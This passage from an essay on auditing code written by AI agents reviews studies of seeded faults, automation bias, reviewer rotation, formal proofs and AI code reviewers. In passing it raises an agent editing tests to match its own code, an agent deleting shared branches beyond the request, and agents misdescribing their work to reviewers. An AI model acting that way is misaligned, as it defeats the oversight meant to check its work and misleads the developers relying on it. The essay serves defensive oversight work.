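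To apply this to code, a team could plant faults in copies of an agent's changes, tell developers that it does so, reveal each fault after the developer's verdict, and block the faulty copy from merging. Bugs that once escaped review would make realistic faults to plant. A team could collect them as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by tracing bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. They obtained 689 usable pairs from public projects.

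The main drawback of seeding faults is the reviewing time it takes. In the experiment with 50 planted displays and 250 real ones, one search in six was a test. A team can measure its catch rate with fewer seeded faults, but not precisely. If a developer catches half of 20 seeded faults, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and with 100 faults it is still about 10.

Seeds can also show roughly how many real faults escape. If a developer finds s of S seeded faults and n real ones, the estimated number of real faults present is

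N = n × S / s

If a developer finds 12 of 20 deliberately planted faults (60%) and nine real ones, the code probably contained about 15 real faults, six of which the developer missed. This estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones, which is likely when the real ones come from an assumption the whole team shares.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

A developer who reads the agent's summary before the code starts the review with a conclusion to agree with. A commitment prompt asks developers for their own judgement before they see the agent's. For example, it might ask what a function should return for a refunded order before showing the agent's tests.

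Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation did. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Developers may therefore resent similar checks, and those who least enjoy effortful thinking may benefit least.

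*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen without such a step. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs with planted quality problems, from duplicated code to logic bugs. For some reviews, the developers started with comments from GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Their final versions of these reviews typically covered 50%, the same as reviews started without any comments. If the developers had searched independently and then added GPT-4's findings, the total would have been about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50).

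Developers who started with GPT-4's comments apparently looked mainly at the code it had commented on. Across all programs, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviews. They reported more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but no more of the severe ones. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after developers have submitted their own, though they didn't test that order.

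Doing it that way won't save time, but there may be little time to save. Developers in another condition received a review that identified every planted problem, but still took about as long as those without help because they had to check each comment against the code.

### Delay and smaller changes

Fresh memory of their own essays made students worse at proofreading them, but waiting two weeks removed that handicap, which is an argument for delaying a review. Simply slowing people down does not seem to work, since forced slower responses did not help people find rare targets in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Any benefit from a delay would have to come from forgetting what one expected to see, or from rest.

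During a two-week wait, other developers may build on the unreviewed change, and the auditor may forget useful details along with the misleading ones. Waiting only until the next morning reduces both risks, but nobody has shown that one night is enough.

The case for smaller changes is stronger. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta grew by 106% in lines of code over a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. That is about three times as much code per developer. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reviewed larger changes less effectively, and they found the same for AI reviewers. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of a change (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of finding its known bug by 0.59, which would lower a 70% chance of finding the bug to 58%. Changes that mixed code,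 tests and settings were also harder to review.

Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide a fault that depends on two separately written parts. An agent might change a date format in one pull request and read the old format in the next, and each might look correct alone. A developer who splits work by purpose, so that each piece makes sense by itself, will have fewer of these problems than one who limits the number of lines in each piece.

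Developers can also review the agent's plan, which is shorter than the code and may reveal assumptions that are hard to see in the code. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten practitioners described how they did this. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through, and one had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues then built a display that separates out a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria. Sixteen developers who tried it directed more of their corrections at what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. This shift in attention does not show that they caught more errors.

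### Second reviewers and rotation

A colleague who has not worked with the agent has no memory of earlier sessions and no habit of approving its work, and may not share the misconceptions written into its rules file. But a second person may add little if both people rely on the same display. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the automation had missed.

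Research on visual search points to a similar problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Chen and Howe) cites a finding that when one reader misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, but it also mentions a study in which double reading reduced the number of rare targets missed.

A second reviewer adds more when the two reviewers find different faults difficult, as the covariance formula implies. In the earlier example, the agent made 100 faults, and one developer missed 20% of the 10 easy ones and 80% of the 90 hard ones, so 74 escaped. A second reviewer with the same strengths, working separately, would reduce that to 58. One with the opposite strengths would reduce it to 16, mostly because this reviewer is good at finding the hard faults and would miss only 26 of the 100 faults working alone.

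The two reviewers should probably read separately. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) recounts research from the 1990s in which inspectors found most defects while preparing alone, and teams that held inspection meetings found no significantly larger share than teams that did not. The second reviewer should also start from the original requirements. In the cancellation example, the agent's rules file wrongly counts the delivery day, an error a colleague could catch by reading the shop's terms instead.

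This doubles the human reading time, and an outsider may know too little about the project to catch defects. On Chromium OS, reviewers who had often reviewed a file before were more likely to catch its security defects.

Rotation involves the same trade-off between independence and knowledge. Some evidence comes from financial auditing, where many countries limit how long one auditor may serve a client. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality reports in an audit firm's first two or three years with a client than in later years, and no evidence of decline after nine or more. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studied China, where the partner in charge must change but the firm can stay. It found that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing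 partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

These results may be compatible, since a new partner inherits the firm's files and staff while a new firm starts with neither. For software, this suggests rotating reviews among people who already know the project. The departing partners' extra corrections also suggest that people check more carefully when they expect a successor to look at their work. The comparison is limited because rotation is meant to keep auditors from getting too close to a paying client, and a developer has no such relationship with an agent.

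### Regular work without AI

Developers could do some of their work without the agent to keep the skills they need for auditing. The evidence for this comes mainly from airline pilots. Their recent practice was a better predictor than their total experience of how accurately they flew by hand. No trial has shown that a fixed amount of programming without an agent preserves a developer's ability to find faults.

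The Polish colonoscopy study gives reason to doubt that continuing to do some work unaided is enough to preserve skill. If AI caused the fall in those doctors' detection rate, their continued unaided work did not prevent it.

Debugging is probably the best use of the time, because it exercises the same judgement as an audit and developers soon find out whether a diagnosis was right. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of working hours. Seeded faults could provide some of the same practice during ordinary reviews, since developers would get feedback that they usually don't get after approving a change.

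### Tests, limits and reversible actions

A team can also rely less on people reading the code, for example by having someone who has seen neither the code nor the agent's tests write new tests from the requirements. For the shop, this person would read the terms, work out that an order delivered on 1 March can be cancelled until 15 March, and write a test for that date, which the agent's code would fail. The team would have to stop the agent from editing the test, or the agent might change it to match the code.

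This takes a second person's time, and the two people will argue whenever they read the terms differently. Those arguments are useful because they expose ambiguities before customers find them. But Knight and Leveson's warning about test data implies that the tests are only as independent as the person who writes them.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects against harmful commands, which reviewers would not see in the finished code. If the agent that cleaned up old branches had only had permission to delete them on the user's own computer, misunderstanding the request would not have affected the shared server. Such a limit works equally well when the developer is tired and has already approved many commands. But it also blocks some legitimate work, and people who find it inconvenient may give the agent wider access.

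Making actions reversible reduces the damage from an escaped fault, but not the chance that a fault escapes. In the earlier calculation, an escaped fault cost $5,000, so a $60 check that finds 60% of faults was worthwhile when more than 2% of changes were faulty. If restoring the previous version within minutes cuts the loss to $500, the break-even fault rate rises to 20%. Developers can then leave more changes unread without being complacent.

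However, restoring the old version doesn't undo a data leak, and people may overestimate what they can reverse. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. One of them said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

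### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and a proof establishes that the code meets it. The proof can cover every input the specification describes, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so an auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. It also describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries after fixing bugs in some of them. If agents can write both code and proofs, developers could read the specifications and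 rely on a proof checker for much of the code.

A proof cannot correct a wrong specification. If the shop's specification wrongly says that customers may cancel up to 13 days after delivery, the checker will accept code that enforces that limit. Proofs also apply only under their stated conditions. For one library for RISC-V chips, Claude proved that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. Someone still has to judge whether such conditions match how people will use the software. A developer who shares the agent's assumption could miss a mistake in the specification or conditions as easily as in the code, though a specification is usually shorter and easier to show to someone who knows the business.

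### AI reviewers

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*).

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In an earlier comparison, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 raised only 10% of the issues human reviewers had reported in 240 pull requests, although about 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems. Yang and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each known to contain a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards. The table shows how often an AI reviewer's five most important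 comments included the bug.

| Model | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%, so the best result is probably out of date. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge from outside the code change.

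All four models did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had let through. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI and human reviewers struggle with the same bugs, though the two groups of bugs may also have differed in other ways. An AI reviewer therefore adds less to a human audit than its overall catch rate suggests.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure partly reflects the test's design. People get credit for all the bugs they caught before the merge and none of the others, so the total is the average of 100% for the first group and the AI's 64.2% for the second. The estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has found. It also assumes that people would search just as widely when given an AI's comments, but developers in an experiment by Tufano and colleagues searched less widely.

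The benchmark also doesn't measure needless objections. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. Anthropic has published a more favourable figure for its own automated reviewer. According to *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Anthropic also estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its Claude website.

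AI reviewers rarely miss a bug because they didn't open the file. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file that contained the bug, 80.2% commented on it, and 56.2% identified the bug. In terms of the four links, the chance of looking was about 0.96, the chance of then commenting on the file was 0.84, and the chance of identifying the bug after commenting was 0.70. The last two figures are approximate because a comment on the right file may concern something else. They still suggest that AI reviewers are most reliable at looking, the step busy people do least well, and that many of their failures are failures of judgement.

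Several models can also make the same mistake. In one case, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. An agent that describes its own work confidently but wrongly could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

Using different models did not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues combined three reviews by GPT-5.6-Sol into one, which raised the share of bugs found from 57.3% to 60.8%. Combining reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as one review. Two of the three models came from the same company, and the combining step may have discarded some correct findings. Still, the result fits Nogueira and colleagues' finding that programs from different models fail together more often than they would if their failures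 were independent. A second model can be worth using, but a team should not treat its review as independent.

### The dispute over reading every line

The growth in agents' output has led some engineers to argue that people should stop reading most of it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the boldest case. He argues that agents can serve every stated purpose of code review faster and more cheaply, and that requiring people to review what agents write is a dead end, because it gives no meaningful assurance and cannot keep up. JetBrains' chief executive expects that manual review could disappear within two years, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The end of manual code review?*

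Some evidence supports the claim about weak assurance. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understood the intent of such code without following every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Rising approval rates and unreviewed changes in other studies also support the claim. Requiring approval for each change therefore does not ensure that anyone examines it.

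The claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is harder to defend. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, objects that Monperrus divides review into separate functions and assumes that a machine able to perform each one can replace the person. When an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", that is itself a finding, because it shows that the code is too complex or its purpose is unclear. A model can process the same code without being confused in this way.

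A model might still predict some of that confusion, since code that models find hard to predict also tends to confuse programmers. And people's confusion is a signal only if they read carefully enough to become confused. A style shared with the agent could weaken that signal further by making an unclear design feel familiar. But Allspaw's point holds for teams that will have to repair the software themselves, because no AI reviewer can tell them whether they understand it.

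Other writers want less reading but still want humans to be responsible. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. Osmani, who discloses that he helps build a coding tool, used to advise developers to review every generated line but no longer does. He still wants every change to get some review and a person to be responsible for the decision to release it. He thinks how much reading a team can give up depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure. He also cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects, so a machine that finds bugs replaces only part of what reviewers do.

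Based on their benchmark, Yang and colleagues similarly would let AI both write and review a change only if it is narrow and has minor consequences. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes already go out without human review. He said changes to payments, access rights or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area.

Such a policy depends on recognising which changes are risky, and that judgement can fail too. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The shop's cancellation deadline is just one number in a line of code, and most people would probably have classed it as safe.

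A team could test its policy by having someone carefully read a random sample of the changes that skipped review. If the reader found no faults in a sample of 299, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unreviewed changes had faults that the reader can recognise. It could also count the faults that users report. Only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that escape into production, so most teams have little evidence of their own about what they would lose by reading less.
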